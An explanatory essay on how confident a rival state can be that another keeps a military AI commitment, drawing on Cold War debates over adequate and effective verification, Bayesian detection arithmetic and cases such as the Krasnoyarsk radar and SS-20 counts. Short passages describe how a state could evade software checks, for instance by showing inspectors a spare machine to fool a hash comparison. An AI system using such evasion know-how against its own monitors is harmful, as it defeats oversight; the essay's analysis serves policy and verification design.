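# Adequate and effective verification: how sure a rival must be of a military AI commitment

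## What is being verified, and what confidence means

A military AI commitment is a state's promise about how its armed forces will use artificial intelligence. It may concern which decisions software can make, which stay with people, or how an automated system will respond to an event such as a missile launch. Rival states have an interest in such promises, as they did in arms control treaties, because each might accept a limit on itself if it could count on the other side to keep the same limit. But a state can break its promise, so the other side wants a way to check. Arms control specialists call this checking verification.

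Woolf (2011) writes in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress, that every treaty carries some risk that violations will go unnoticed, or be noticed only after they have done harm. A state that receives a promise therefore has to decide how much confidence is enough. American officials argued over that question during the Cold War, calling the standard "adequate" verification in the 1970s and "effective" verification in the 1980s. The same question arises when the promise concerns the behaviour of software.

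### Declarations, procedures and proofs

The simplest commitment is a plain-language declaration. In Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), for example, the US Treasury secretary described an understanding between Presidents Trump and Xi that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Such a declaration leaves a rival to guess which software is in use, what would trigger it, and how much the human can change. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as credible when other actors believe that whoever made it will follow through. Credibility therefore depends on the audience's beliefs, which may be wrong about whether the state is sincere.

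A state can go further and show its rival all or part of the rule, code or model that it says its military AI follows. This is a disclosed decision procedure. The rival can study it, run it on invented crises and look for loopholes, but cannot tell from the disclosed copy whether it matches the one in the command centre. The state could run a different program, or run the disclosed one and replace it later.

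A deployment proof is evidence a state gives its rival that the disclosed procedure is the one actually running. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, suggests using a cryptographic hash as one part of such a proof. A hash is a short string computed from a piece of software, and it changes if anyone alters the software. An inspector can record the hash on a first visit, compute it again on later visits and compare the results.

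A matching hash covers only the machine under inspection. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) study rules for large AI data centres, under which a "Prover" wants to show compliance and a "Verifier" checks it. The verifier must confirm that declared computers did what the prover reports, including that their outputs came from the claimed model. It must also establish that no undeclared computers are doing something else. A prover who means to cheat will choose the route least likely to be caught, so the chance of detection for the whole arrangement is roughly that of its weakest check.

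A rival could be certain that the running software matches the disclosed software and still be unsure what it will do. A competent reader can work out what a few lines of conventional code will do, but a trained model may depart from the written specification of how it should behave. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines how a state could credibly bind itself in its use of powerful AI, notes that current training methods sometimes fail to produce the intended behaviour.

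### An example with two clauses

Suppose state A has put an automated system in charge of some of its missiles and gives its rival, state B, the text of the procedure it says the system follows. Under this procedure, the system will never strike first and will always retaliate if B strikes. B must judge whether A is actually running this procedure.

If B believes the first clause, it has no reason to fire early for fear that A is about to. If it believes the second, it expects A to retaliate against any attack. A could break the first clause by running a version with a hidden exception that fires first when B's forces look unready. It could break the second by running a version that holds back after an attack, because A's leaders would rather not carry out the retaliation they threatened. A has reason to hide either departure, because B would prepare against the exception and might exploit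 the restraint.

All these versions behave alike on an ordinary day, when nobody has attacked, the condition for the exception has not arisen, and the system does nothing. B's task also differs from counting missiles, whose silos a satellite can photograph. AI algorithms, as Mittelsteadt points out, run without visible markers and are often too complex for even talented engineers to decipher. States also guard them closely, and A has a particular reason to, since a full copy of the procedure might show B how to stay just below the threshold for retaliation.

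Successful verification would also create risks. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that commitments made through AI systems can remove any recourse in high-stakes situations and can enable extortion and brinkmanship. If B becomes convinced that A's retaliation is automatic, it also has to worry that a faulty sensor could trigger retaliation for an attack that never happened.

### Monitoring and verification

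Monitoring means collecting data, and verification means judging from that data whether A is complying. Suppose B's monitoring device at one of A's command centres shows that the hash of the running software no longer matches the one on record. To verify compliance, B's analysts must then work out whether the cause is a security patch, a failing disk or a new procedure. If it is a patch, someone must decide whether the commitment allowed patches. Woolf describes this evaluation as essentially political, because the wording of an agreement may not settle the case and the data will almost certainly leave some doubt.

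*Verification*, a 1985 book by Allan Krass for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), traces the same path from raw data to a government's response and shows how little the technical stages may settle. SALT II, the US-Soviet arms treaty of 1979, forbade certain changes of more than 5% in a missile's throw-weight, roughly the load it can carry. Krass suggests that the available techniques might establish a 5% change with only about 50% confidence. An official would still have to judge whether the other side had complied. Officials can also reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, as SIPRI says happened with the SALT agreements. The Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations reported excellent compliance, and the Reagan administration emphatically rejected those reports.

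*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as ways to give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations.

### Alarms, misses and time

A method's detection probability is the chance that it raises an alarm when there is a violation. If A secretly replaced its procedure a hundred times and B's check raised an alarm on ninety of them, the detection probability would be about 90%. The false alarm rate is the chance that the method raises an alarm when there is no violation. If A ran the disclosed procedure and harmless faults still set off an alarm in five of every hundred checks, that rate would be 5%.

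With a given instrument, the verifier can usually cut false alarms only by making the check less sensitive to real violations. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, draws this trade-off as a curve. It runs from challenging everything, which catches every violation but wrongly accuses every honest partner, to accepting everything, which accuses nobody and catches no violations. A stricter threshold moves the verifier along this curve, while a better instrument shifts the curve itself, so the verifier can reduce both kinds of error at once.

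A militarily significant violation is cheating large enough to change the other side's security. A hidden condition that lets A's system fire first would qualify, but correcting a spelling mistake in the system's log would not. One extra missile in an arsenal of a thousand changes little, so a cheater has to build many, and each gives the verifier another chance to notice. With software, altering a single line of code can be enough, because it can reverse the first clause of A's procedure.

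Timely detection is detection early enough for a response that denies the cheater the benefit. If A needs a day to exploit a change of procedure and B needs an hour to put its forces on alert, an alarm within the first few hours is timely. The 2022 safeguards glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) takes 8 kilograms of plutonium as the approximate amount from which a state might make a bomb. It estimates that turning plutonium metal into weapon components takes 7 to 10 days, but one to three months if the plutonium is still inside used reactor fuel. Those times help to set how often inspectors must come. A software change has no comparable built-in delay. A could install a new procedure in minutes, so a monthly inspection would be far too late unless something else slowed A down.

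### Accuracy and confidence

Suppose B has a test that detects 90% of violations and raises a false alarm on 5% of compliant systems. B runs it on A's system and gets no alarm. How sure B can now be that A is complying depends partly on what B believed before the test, so B can't infer 90% or 95% confidence from the test's error rates alone.

In a thousand cases where B starts out 90% sure that A is complying, A is complying in about 900 and cheating in about 100. The test passes 855 of the complying cases and raises a false alarm on the other 45. It misses 10 of the cheating cases. A is therefore complying in 855 of the 865 cases with a clean result, so a clean result leaves B about 98.8% sure. If B starts out only 50% sure, the test passes 475 of the 500 complying cases and 50 of the 500 cheating cases, so a clean result leaves B about 90.5% sure.

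This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence. With $p$ for B's starting belief that A is complying, $d$ for the detection probability and $f$ for the false alarm rate, B's belief after a clean test is

$$\frac{p(1-f)}{p(1-f)+(1-p)(1-d)}$$

The rule is easier to use with odds. A clean result is $0.95/0.10 = 9.5$ times as likely from an honest A as from a cheating one, so it multiplies the odds of compliance by 9.5 wherever they began. The rule works for alarms too:

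| B's belief in compliance before the test | Belief in compliance after no alarm | Chance that an alarm is a real violation |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.9% | 15% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 67% |
| 50% | 90.5% | 95% |
| 10% | 51% | 99% |

The last column matters to a verifier who trusts its partner. If the verifier starts out 99% sure that the partner is complying, more than five in six alarms are false, even though the test is the same.

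Nobody has a good way to measure the starting belief. Weissenberger treats it as a spread of probabilities over three kinds of partner: one that always complies, one that always violates, and one that would like to violate but can be deterred. This makes the uncertainty explicit but doesn't explain where the probabilities come from. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017), which applies Bayesian models to arms inspections, notes that prior data are hard to find in this field. In practice the starting belief changes with politics. Woolf recounts that many Americans in the 1970s and 1980s assumed the Soviet Union would try to cheat and imagined elaborate ways it might do so. In 2002 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told the Senate that a new arms treaty with Russia needed no detailed verification measures because neither side had an interest in evading it.

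B can make up for a low starting belief with more tests. If B began at 50%, a second clean result of the same quality would raise its confidence from 90.5% to about 98.9%, but only if the two tests fail independently. If A fooled the hash check by showing the inspector a spare machine, it can show the same machine again, and the second result adds almost nothing. This is why Baker and colleagues want several layers of verification that work in largely separate ways, from security features inside chips to interviews with staff. The 90% must also hold against the best trick A can find, which is much harder to establish than the test's performance against a careless cheat.

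### Two meanings of "enough"

Asking whether verification is "enough" involves two questions. Is the chance of detection high enough to make cheating unattractive to A? And is B well enough protected if A cheats anyway?

Mittelsteadt treats deterrence as a second goal, which a check may serve even when it cannot guarantee catching a cheater in time. Whether a check deters A depends on what A would gain from a secret change, what it would lose if B found out, and how likely it thinks discovery is. Whether the check protects B depends on how soon B would find out, what B could still do then, and how much harm B would suffer if it never found out. A check with a 30% chance of detecting cheating might deter a government that has little to gain and a great deal to lose, but if that government cheated anyway, B would miss it 70% of the time.

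In *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, O'Neill (1991) uses a simple model to argue that a system with more ambiguous findings may be better at deterring violations and avoiding false alarms than one with clearer findings.

B also risks different things under the two clauses. If the first is false, B may stand down its forces and then suffer a surprise attack. If the second is false, B has passed up an attack that A would have left unanswered.

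## How governments defined adequate and effective verification

The United States cannot ratify a treaty without the Senate's consent, so American officials had to explain in public how much verification was enough. Their main definitions, none of which contains a percentage, cover with varying care how large a violation must be to matter, how soon the United States would find it, what the country could still do in response, and how confident officials were about all this.

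### Adequacy under Nixon and Carter

President Richard Nixon set out an early version of the standard in July 1969, before the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union began. He did so in his *Letter From President Nixon to the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, addressed to Gerard Smith, who was about to lead the American delegation. Nixon would accept limits on American forces only if he was sure of detecting a Soviet failure to keep the matching limits "in sufficient time to protect our security interests". He accepted that complete assurance might not be possible, "but the margin of uncertainty must be reasonable", and he would decide what was reasonable. He named no minimum size of violation, but a violation too small to affect those security interests would fall outside his test.

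Nixon also wanted to avoid "divisive disputes" at home about Soviet compliance, and thought it his duty to give the public persuasive evidence of compliance as well as of cheating. The letter fits the political scientist Nancy Gallagher's description of adequacy as a political settlement, because Nixon wanted enough checking to keep Americans from quarrelling over the treaty as well as to warn him of danger.

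The wording became more definite during the 1970s. Under Nixon, Ford and Carter, a treaty counted as adequately verifiable if American intelligence would detect, in time to respond effectively, any cheating that posed "a significant military risk" or affected the strategic balance. Allan Krass quotes this formula in *The politics of verification*, a chapter of his 1985 SIPRI book. In 1977 Congress wrote "adequate verification" into the law governing the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The House had suggested "effective", but the Senate preferred "adequate" because it thought the word less ambiguous.

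The agency listed four factors that affect adequacy: how friendly or hostile the states are, how much risk a violation would pose, how easily the other side could respond, and what political benefits the treaty would bring. By these criteria, the same monitoring equipment could be adequate for one treaty but not for another.

Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, defended the standard in his 1979 testimony on SALT II by describing a "double bind" for a Soviet cheater. He argued that cheating on a scale small enough to escape notice would bring too little military gain to justify the political risk, while anything large enough to affect the military balance would come to light in time for the United States to act.

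Brown's argument depends on two inequalities. Let $s_d$ be the smallest violation that monitoring would reliably reveal, and $s_m$ the smallest that would be militarily significant. Nothing important can hide below the level of detection if

$$s_d < s_m$$

Now let $t_d$ be the time the United States needs to detect a violation, $t_r$ the time it needs to respond, and $t_e$ the time the cheater needs to exploit the violation. The response comes soon enough if

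$$t_d + t_r < t_e$$

With missiles, $t_e$ was long. In April 1979, after the United States lost its monitoring stations in Iran, The New York Times reported Brown's estimate that the country would need about a year to regain enough capability to verify SALT II adequately. He suggested that the gap would not be decisive, because the main problem was establishing the characteristics of new or modified Soviet missiles. A major weapons programme took ten years or more, so a year of poorer monitoring still left time to respond. A secret software change may satisfy neither inequality, because it can be tiny and quick.

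A treaty could also count as adequately verifiable when a good deal of misbehaviour was expected. In 1979 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would push any advantage in SALT II's provisions or ambiguities as far as it could, and would probably continue nearly all its concealment practices. The Carter administration nevertheless welcomed the committee's findings. In the White House's *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), it said they justified its conclusion that the treaty was "adequately verifiable", and added that the Soviet Union could conceal still more without the treaty.

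One senator told Brown that the word "adequately" bothered him, and asked how Mrs Brown would feel if her husband came home and said he had been adequately faithful. Brown replied that "in that case as in this" it would depend on the alternative offered. He was judging adequacy by comparing an imperfectly verified treaty with no treaty at all.

### The case for a stricter standard

Critics had worried about small violations before Ronald Reagan took office. *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called for safeguards against "incremental violations" that could alter the military balance. This objection is consistent with Brown's concern with military significance, but his first inequality does not address it, because twenty violations could each fall below $s_m$ while their sum exceeded it.

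Reagan's officials added a political objection. According to Woolf, they believed that the Soviet Union had shown it might break treaty provisions even where this posed no military risk to the United States. If Moscow seemed free to violate agreements, Washington would suffer politically. The United States therefore needed to detect smaller violations too, so that it could respond politically.

Supporters of this view also thought that tolerating small violations would convince a cheater that cheating was safe. Krass quotes one who warned against overlooking them "lest we lose our credibility in insisting on adherence in large". The warning points to a weakness in the double bind. Brown relied on "political risks" to discourage small cheating that had no military value, but those risks exist only if someone objects when the cheating is discovered. When the Reagan administration accused the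 Soviet Union of violations, Gerard Smith replied that they had no "substantial" military significance. If governments always responded that way, small cheating would carry little political risk.

Dewey (1987), in *The Verification Issue*, another Heritage Foundation paper, attacked the assumptions behind adequacy more broadly. He wrote that its defenders had assumed that the mere possibility of detection would deter violations, that cheating would be irrational because the treaties mattered so much, and that any secret advantage would be insignificant. He considered all three assumptions false, arguing that the Soviet Union had not been deterred, that some of its violations were militarily significant, and that it had faced almost no political or military penalty for them.

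Part of Dewey's complaint is about the American response to violations, which better monitoring would not necessarily improve. Woolf reports that many analysts at the time expected the United States to do nothing about violations it detected, because it would lack either the military capability or the political will. If they were right, a stricter detection standard would reveal more violations without leading the United States to act on them.

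The administration's practical requirements took some time to become clear. Eugene Rostow, Reagan's first director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said that the United States would no longer confine negotiations to what satellites and other remote systems could observe. It would first decide which limits mattered strategically, then design measures to verify them. Those measures should give timely warning of actual threats and "limit the likelihood of ambiguous situations developing". Dewey understood the change from "adequate" to "effective" to mean an emphasis on on-site inspection.

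Soviet officials asked how much inspection they should have to tolerate, and Krass finds no Soviet attempt to define a minimum level of verification. The officials insisted that inspection must not infringe sovereignty or assume total distrust. They also maintained that no serious violation could stay hidden for very long.

### Nitze and the INF Treaty

The Reagan administration had to apply its standard to a treaty of its own in December 1987, when Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of land-based missiles. Paul Nitze, a presidential adviser who had led the American delegation when the talks began, defended the treaty in a speech the following week. The CIA's declassified *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988) includes the text of the speech.

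Nitze said verification was meant to make sure that the other side had not exceeded the limits "in any militarily significant way", and to detect any such violation in time to respond. The ability to detect and respond would also deter violations. This was what the president meant when he called for effective verification.

When Nitze testified on the treaty, he added a purpose for the response. He said the United States would be able to respond effectively and "thereby deny the other side the benefit of the violation" (quoted in Hafemeister 2005, *Presidential Report to the Congress*). A diplomatic protest would not meet that condition, and neither would an American build-up that began after the Soviet Union had used its advantage.

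Inspectors could count the declared missiles, watch their destruction, return to former bases at short notice and monitor the output of a factory that had assembled them. Nitze did not claim that inspectors could find every hidden missile. But if the Soviet Union kept some missiles in secret, it could not test them, train troops to use them or maintain the necessary bases without being detected. Nitze concluded that it could not keep a militarily significant force in secret, even if it managed to hide individual missiles.

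This reasoning extends the double bind from the weapon to everything that makes it useful. It applies poorly to a military AI because A's engineers could test a secret version of the procedure in simulation, inside a building, and the missile crews might need no new training, since their tasks would not change.

Nitze also explained why the United States had not demanded more. Only inspections anywhere and at any time, with no right of refusal, would offer hope of a guarantee, and the United States did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same rights on its territory. How confident each side could be therefore depended partly on how much access it was willing to give.

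Nitze testified in 1988, while American officials were disputing how many of the missiles the Soviet Union possessed. Woolf quotes him as having "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not deploy a militarily meaningful force for any period without a "very real prospect" that the United States would get "some indication" of it. He was highly confident only that the United States would have a real chance of seeing some sign of such a force. Even if he was right, officials might still have had to decide what an ambiguous sign meant.

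### Baker and patterns of marginal violations

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 limited long-range missiles and bombers but allowed each side to keep thousands of warheads. A numerical limit is harder to verify than a complete ban, under which one missile is evidence of a violation, because an inspector who finds a missile must also know how many others exist.

Secretary of State James Baker repeated Nitze's definition at the Senate's START hearings in 1992 and, according to Hafemeister, added that verification should reveal "patterns of marginal violations that do not present immediate risk to U.S. security". The addition reflects both earlier objections to adequacy, that small violations might accumulate and that they might show what the other side was willing to do.

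Baker's added sentence requires detecting a pattern of marginal violations, which is a weaker requirement than detecting every small one. A pattern takes time to appear, and the sentence sets no deadline for detection and describes no response. For a military AI, meeting this requirement might mean noticing that A kept making small undeclared updates, even if each had an innocent explanation.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance with the START Treaty* (1992) shows how much uncertainty the standard allowed. Intelligence agencies had less than high confidence in their ability to monitor undeployed mobile missiles, the number of warheads actually on some missiles, and compliance with some rules on cruise missiles and bombers. The director of central intelligence could neither confirm nor refute the Soviet figures for missiles in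 storage, though he judged that there was no large programme to hide several hundred or more. The administration still considered the treaty as a whole "effectively verifiable".

The United States accepted some of this uncertainty deliberately. It had sought continuous monitoring at the factories that made solid rocket motors, which would have helped it detect undeclared mobile missiles. It gave up the demand in return for Soviet concessions on two American bombers.

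The Joint Chiefs of Staff judged the military risk from the agencies' scenarios for cheating to be minimal, but declined to say how many secretly deployed missiles would be militarily significant. Without that number, nobody outside the military could test Brown's first inequality. The committee would have preferred the Joint Chiefs to specify significant types and levels of cheating before the agencies published their scenarios. Anyone who sets the threshold after seeing the scenarios can place it just above the amount of cheating the agencies might miss.

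The Senate also required the president to report on the military significance of past violations and past compliance. Hafemeister, who worked for the Foreign Relations Committee when it drew up this condition, found the March 1993 report inadequate. It devoted 11 pages to violations and 1.3 pages to a net assessment, and included little analysis of the military significance of either the violations or the compliance.

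The administration was confident in START largely because it thought Russia was neither able nor inclined to cheat. The committee agreed that the diminished threat was critical to its own confidence. It wrote that the same limits on monitoring would have caused much more concern if the Soviet Union had still been united, aggressive and militarily effective. A judgement that appeared to be about the treaty's verification measures therefore also included what officials already believed about the other side.

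### Catching and deterring

The documents don't support the common summary of the two standards, which is that one required the United States to catch significant cheating and the other required it only to deter such cheating.

The clearest definition based on deterrence comes from the researchers Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman, who prepared a paper for a mock Senate hearing in Ohio in June 1979. In the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), they called verification adequate when it "makes the chances of timely discovery high enough to deter a significant violation". They also required enough warning for the United States to protect itself. Nitze's definition of effective verification, eight years later, also included both timely detection and deterrence, but it began with detection and treated deterrence as one of its effects.

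| Definition | Size of violation | Time and response | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nixon, 1969 | Not stated | Soon enough to protect security interests | A "reasonable" margin of uncertainty |
| Brown, 1979 | Enough to affect the military balance | Soon enough to take any action required | Not quantified |
| Milburn and Watman, 1979 | Significant | Timely discovery, with warning enough to react | High enough to deter |
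| Nitze, 1987–88 | Militarily significant | Soon enough to deny the cheater the benefit | High, but not perfect |
| Baker, 1992 | Militarily significant, plus patterns of marginal violations | As Nitze for significant violations; not stated for marginal ones | Not quantified |

The summary draws a real distinction but labels it wrongly. Krass asks how likely a network of instruments should be to detect a secret nuclear test. A government that wants assurance of finding a test might demand a 90% chance of detection, while one that believes even a modest risk of exposure would deter the other side might settle for 30%. An engineer could not tell from the word "adequate" or "effective" which network to build, although the Congressional Research Service (1982) recorded that experts attached verbal levels of confidence to their judgements of adequacy.

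Milburn and Watman offered a calculation of their own. A new weapon must pass through development, testing, production and deployment. Suppose that the United States had only a 50% chance of detecting each stage, which they regarded as a pessimistic assumption. The chance that all four would escape notice is

$$0.5^4 = 0.0625$$

so the United States would detect at least one stage about 94% of the time. As with B's repeated tests of A's software, this holds only if the chances are independent.

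The result also depends on what counts as detection. Milburn and Watman thought that a suspicion, short of proof beyond reasonable doubt, should be enough for the United States to ask questions, and that the Soviet reply would provide further evidence. This low standard of proof makes an early alarm more useful but also means more alarms will be false.

Woolf says the two standards differ over violations that would do political but not military harm. She adds that in practice, particularly in testimony supporting a treaty, they seemed quite similar. In 2011 she described effective verification in general terms as confidence in detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond, which is almost word for word the test she gives for adequate verification in the 1970s.

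The means of verification changed more than the definition did. SALT had relied mainly on satellites, radar and other systems outside the other country's territory. INF added detailed data exchanges and on-site inspections. American senators in 1988 therefore had more evidence about compliance than senators in 1979, though officials gave them much the same test for judging verification.

### A quarrel about doctrine

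Krass argues that disputes over verification were often really about military doctrine. Gerard Smith, for example, believed that nuclear weapons served mainly to deter the other side from using its own. On this view, if both countries could retaliate after any attack, neither would gain much from a few extra missiles. Others thought that even a marginal advantage could help a government coerce its opponent. People with these opposing views could agree about $s_d$, the smallest violation that intelligence would detect, and still disagree about whether a treaty was verifiable, because they assigned different values to $s_m$.

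One proposal to end the production of nuclear explosive material shows how much military and political judgments of adequacy could differ. Its supporters would have called the ban adequately verifiable if monitoring could detect secret production exceeding 10% of the American stockpile over ten years. Krass calculates that 1% of the stockpile was enough for at least 1,000 weapons, so material for about 1,000 weapons a year could have gone undetected. A strategist might think this made little difference between arsenals that were already so large, but Brown pointed out that an accusation that the president had accepted so many secret bombs would probably be on the front page of the New York Times.

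Krass discusses an earlier analysis that divided American attitudes into three schools. The "substantive" school cares about militarily significant violations. The "legalistic" school considers every breach important because it bears on whether the other side keeps its word. The "metaphysical" school starts from the suspicion that the Soviet Union is cheating successfully, which Krass illustrates with the saying "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden."

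He dismisses the saying as a tautology, which it is. It nevertheless contains a fair warning, since a record without discovered violations means little unless one knows how likely discovery was. The trouble comes when someone assumes that a competent cheater will always escape. Such a person puts the detection probability $d$ at zero. If false alarms are also negligible, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of compliance by

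$$\frac{1-f}{1-d} = \frac{1-0}{1-0} = 1$$

and a clean inspection changes nothing. No amount of verification of that kind could reassure someone who began from this position.

The legalistic approach is more workable, but Krass thought it would put great strain on a treaty. Monitoring would have to be closer, which would raise the false alarm rate, and analysts would have to resolve more ambiguous cases. He also saw an inconsistency in treating arms agreements as contracts while presuming the other party guilty. In his book's conclusion, SIPRI recommends the older test of timely detection of militarily significant violations. Krass wrote that a standard that gave every violation equal importance could not survive the political tensions it helped to create.

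The later record partly supports Krass. Nitze and Baker both kept military significance central to their definitions, and neither treated all violations alike. Their testimony also gives some support to his view that the change from "adequate" to "effective" was little more than a symbolic break with previous administrations. But he underestimated how soon the demand for stricter verification might produce results. He thought the inspection of declared facilities was promising but expected it to come slowly. The INF Treaty introduced it on Soviet and American territory only two years after his book appeared.

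His recommendation also does not explain the small violations. A government may reasonably ignore their military effect and still learn from them about its rival's intentions. If A breaks a minor rule about giving notice of software updates, B may become less willing to believe A's promise never to strike first. Baker's attention to patterns lets B draw that inference without treating every late notification as a crisis.

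### The Moscow Treaty and New START

By 2002 the American government was prepared to sign an arms treaty, the Moscow Treaty, with no verification provisions. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee heard that the United States and Russia would each cut their deployed strategic warheads from about 6,000 to between 1,700 and 2,200. Rumsfeld (2002) began his testimony, *Moving Towards a Post-Arms Control Relationship*, with President Bush's wish to leave the old hostility and distrust behind.

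Rumsfeld claimed that neither side had an interest in evading the treaty. According to Woolf, he also said that the United States no longer sized its forces in response to a Russian threat and would make its reductions whether or not Russia did. A Russian violation would therefore give Washington no reason to change its plans. In Brown's terms, Rumsfeld had set $s_m$ so high that no likely violation would reach it.

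The treaty would have been hard to verify anyway. It contained no agreed definition of the warheads it limited, so each side declared its own count. The limit applied only on 31 December 2012, so, as Woolf points out, neither country could comply with or violate it before then. The administration said monitoring under START would continue, but that system did not provide the information needed to check the new limit.

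Rumsfeld's argument was coherent as long as his assumptions about Russia held. It applies only to a promise the other side does not rely on. If B would keep its forces on the same alert whatever A's software did, B would not need proof of what A was running. But then A's disclosure would not change B's behaviour, and A may have made it to get B to lower its alert.

The United States and Russia returned to verification with New START, which they signed in April 2010. A year earlier, Presidents Obama and Medvedev had jointly promised "effective verification measures", so both governments now shared a term that the Reagan administration had used against Soviet cheating. The new system was simpler and cheaper than START's, though it kept on-site inspections, data exchanges and notifications. Senators disagreed over whether the system would provide enough information, but they approved the treaty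 by 71 votes to 26.

Robert Gates, the defense secretary, told the Senate in 2010 that Russia would be unable to achieve militarily significant cheating under New START. He cited both the verification system and the ability of American forces to survive an attack and adapt, so his judgement depended on how well the United States could withstand a violation as well as on how likely it was to detect one. The treaty expired in February 2026.

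## Treaty violations that were caught, missed or disputed

Harold Brown and Paul Nitze predicted that if the Soviet Union cheated enough to matter, the United States would notice in time to act. Four disputes over Soviet and Russian compliance show how accurate those predictions were. They concern a radar in Siberia, a count of missiles, a secret biological weapons programme and a cruise missile.

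### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 kept both superpowers largely undefended against long-range missiles, so that each could rely on its ability to retaliate. Large radars posed a problem for the negotiators, because a radar that warns of an attack may also be able to guide interceptors towards the incoming warheads. They therefore agreed that each country could build new early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outwards.

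In July 1983 American analysts identified a radar that broke this rule at Abalakovo, near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The CIA compared its progress with that of similar radars and estimated that work had begun two to two and a half years earlier and that the outside could be finished by 1986. The agency thought the radar was for early warning.

The Soviet government said the radar would track objects in space. In his findings of January 1984, President Reagan stated that the Soviet Union had "almost certainly violated" the treaty (Reagan Library, 1984). In a December 1986 note translated by the National Security Archive, Vitaly Katayev of the Communist Party's Central Committee staff privately conceded that the radar contradicted the treaty, because its antenna faced into Soviet territory.

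The Soviet Union's motive was practical, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), by the arms control analyst Michael Krepon. The article draws on a book by two former Soviet experts who took part in the negotiations. The Soviet Union needed to watch for missiles from the north-east, but a permitted site such as Norilsk had severe weather and nothing to support construction, so the defence minister and the General Staff chose the cheaper site inland.

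American officials agreed that the installation at Krasnoyarsk was a radar but disagreed about its purpose. According to The New York Times' *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (1986), the Defense Department stressed that it might be an early step towards a nationwide missile defence, while CIA officials said it could provide warning of an attack. Hoffman (2010), in *The Glasnost tours*, describes a secret CIA report of June 1986 that correctly identified the radar's purpose and the reason for its location.

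The response took much longer than the detection. In September 1987 the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov brought members of the US Congress to the site, where they took more than 1,000 photographs. The next month Gorbachev offered to halt construction for a year, but Secretary of State George Shultz insisted that the Soviets dismantle the radar. Hoffman recounts that in November five senior Soviet officials, including Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, recommended seeking American concessions in return for action on the radar.

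By July 1988 American agencies had voted three to two to call the Soviet radar a "material breach" of the ABM treaty, a legal finding that would have allowed the United States to abandon the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Accuse Soviets of ABM Breach, Reagan Urged* (1988). At a later meeting in Geneva, the United States said new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the Soviet Union levelled the radar, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

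Gorbachev gave way in September 1989, and the next month Shevardnadze publicly admitted an "open violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. American officials did not see evidence that dismantling had begun until May 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990), almost seven years after the radar was discovered.

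Verification had worked by Brown's test, because the United States found the radar years before it could operate, and a nationwide defence would have needed much more than one radar. Hafemeister judges that the radar was not militarily significant for helping to shoot down American missiles. Krepon adds that either side could have quickly destroyed such an installation in wartime.

A stricter detection standard would have added little, since the United States had already found the radar and was nearly certain of the violation. The case supports the political argument for the stricter standard, because the United States kept objecting to a violation that posed little military danger and the Soviet Union eventually reversed it. But the pressure worked because Gorbachev wanted a treaty on long-range weapons and the United States could refuse to agree to one.

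### Counting the SS-20s

The SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile with three warheads, was the main target of the INF Treaty. When the Soviet Union declared that it had 650 of them, American agencies disagreed about whether to believe it. Press reports in a CIA file from early 1988 give the competing estimates. The CIA and the State Department had previously estimated 550 to 600, fewer than the declared number, and raised their figure to 700. A draft of the main joint intelligence estimate put the number at 950, and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) put it at 1,000 to 1,200.

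Much of the disagreement came from an assumption about spare missiles. If $L$ is the number of missiles deployed on launchers and $r$ the number of spares for each, the total is

$$N = L(1+r)$$

The administration counted 441 deployed missiles. One spare for each would bring the total to 882, but the Soviet declaration implied about one spare for every two deployed missiles. Some analysts thought there were five missiles per launcher, which produced estimates as high as 2,250. American intelligence could observe the bases reasonably well, but a stored missile could be in any large building.

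Senator Jesse Helms, the treaty's leading opponent, called the Soviet figure "absurdly low" and produced a top-secret document to support his criticism, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Secret Paper Fuels Debate on Arms Pact*. CIA director William Webster confirmed that the material was substantively accurate. But he warned that it was not enough on its own to judge whether the United States could monitor the treaty, according to Papers Past's *Ratifications of I.N.F. pact begin*.

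If the draft estimate was right, the Soviet Union could have kept 300 missiles with 900 warheads. Nitze answered that such a force would decay without tests and training. *Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence, United States Senate* (1989) says the Defense Department discussed what levels of cheating it considered militarily significant, but the hearings were closed and the committee published no figure. The committee obtained a commitment to pay for more intelligence collection.

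By the end of May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 654 SS-20s, according to the Senate data that Hafemeister reproduces. That was close to the number it had declared, but it could not settle the dispute, because a government with a secret reserve would also have destroyed its declared missiles. Later evidence was better. The presidential compliance report of March 1993 listed no hidden SS-20 force, and nobody has found one since the Soviet Union collapsed. The DIA's estimate was probably wrong, though nobody could have shown this when the Senate voted.

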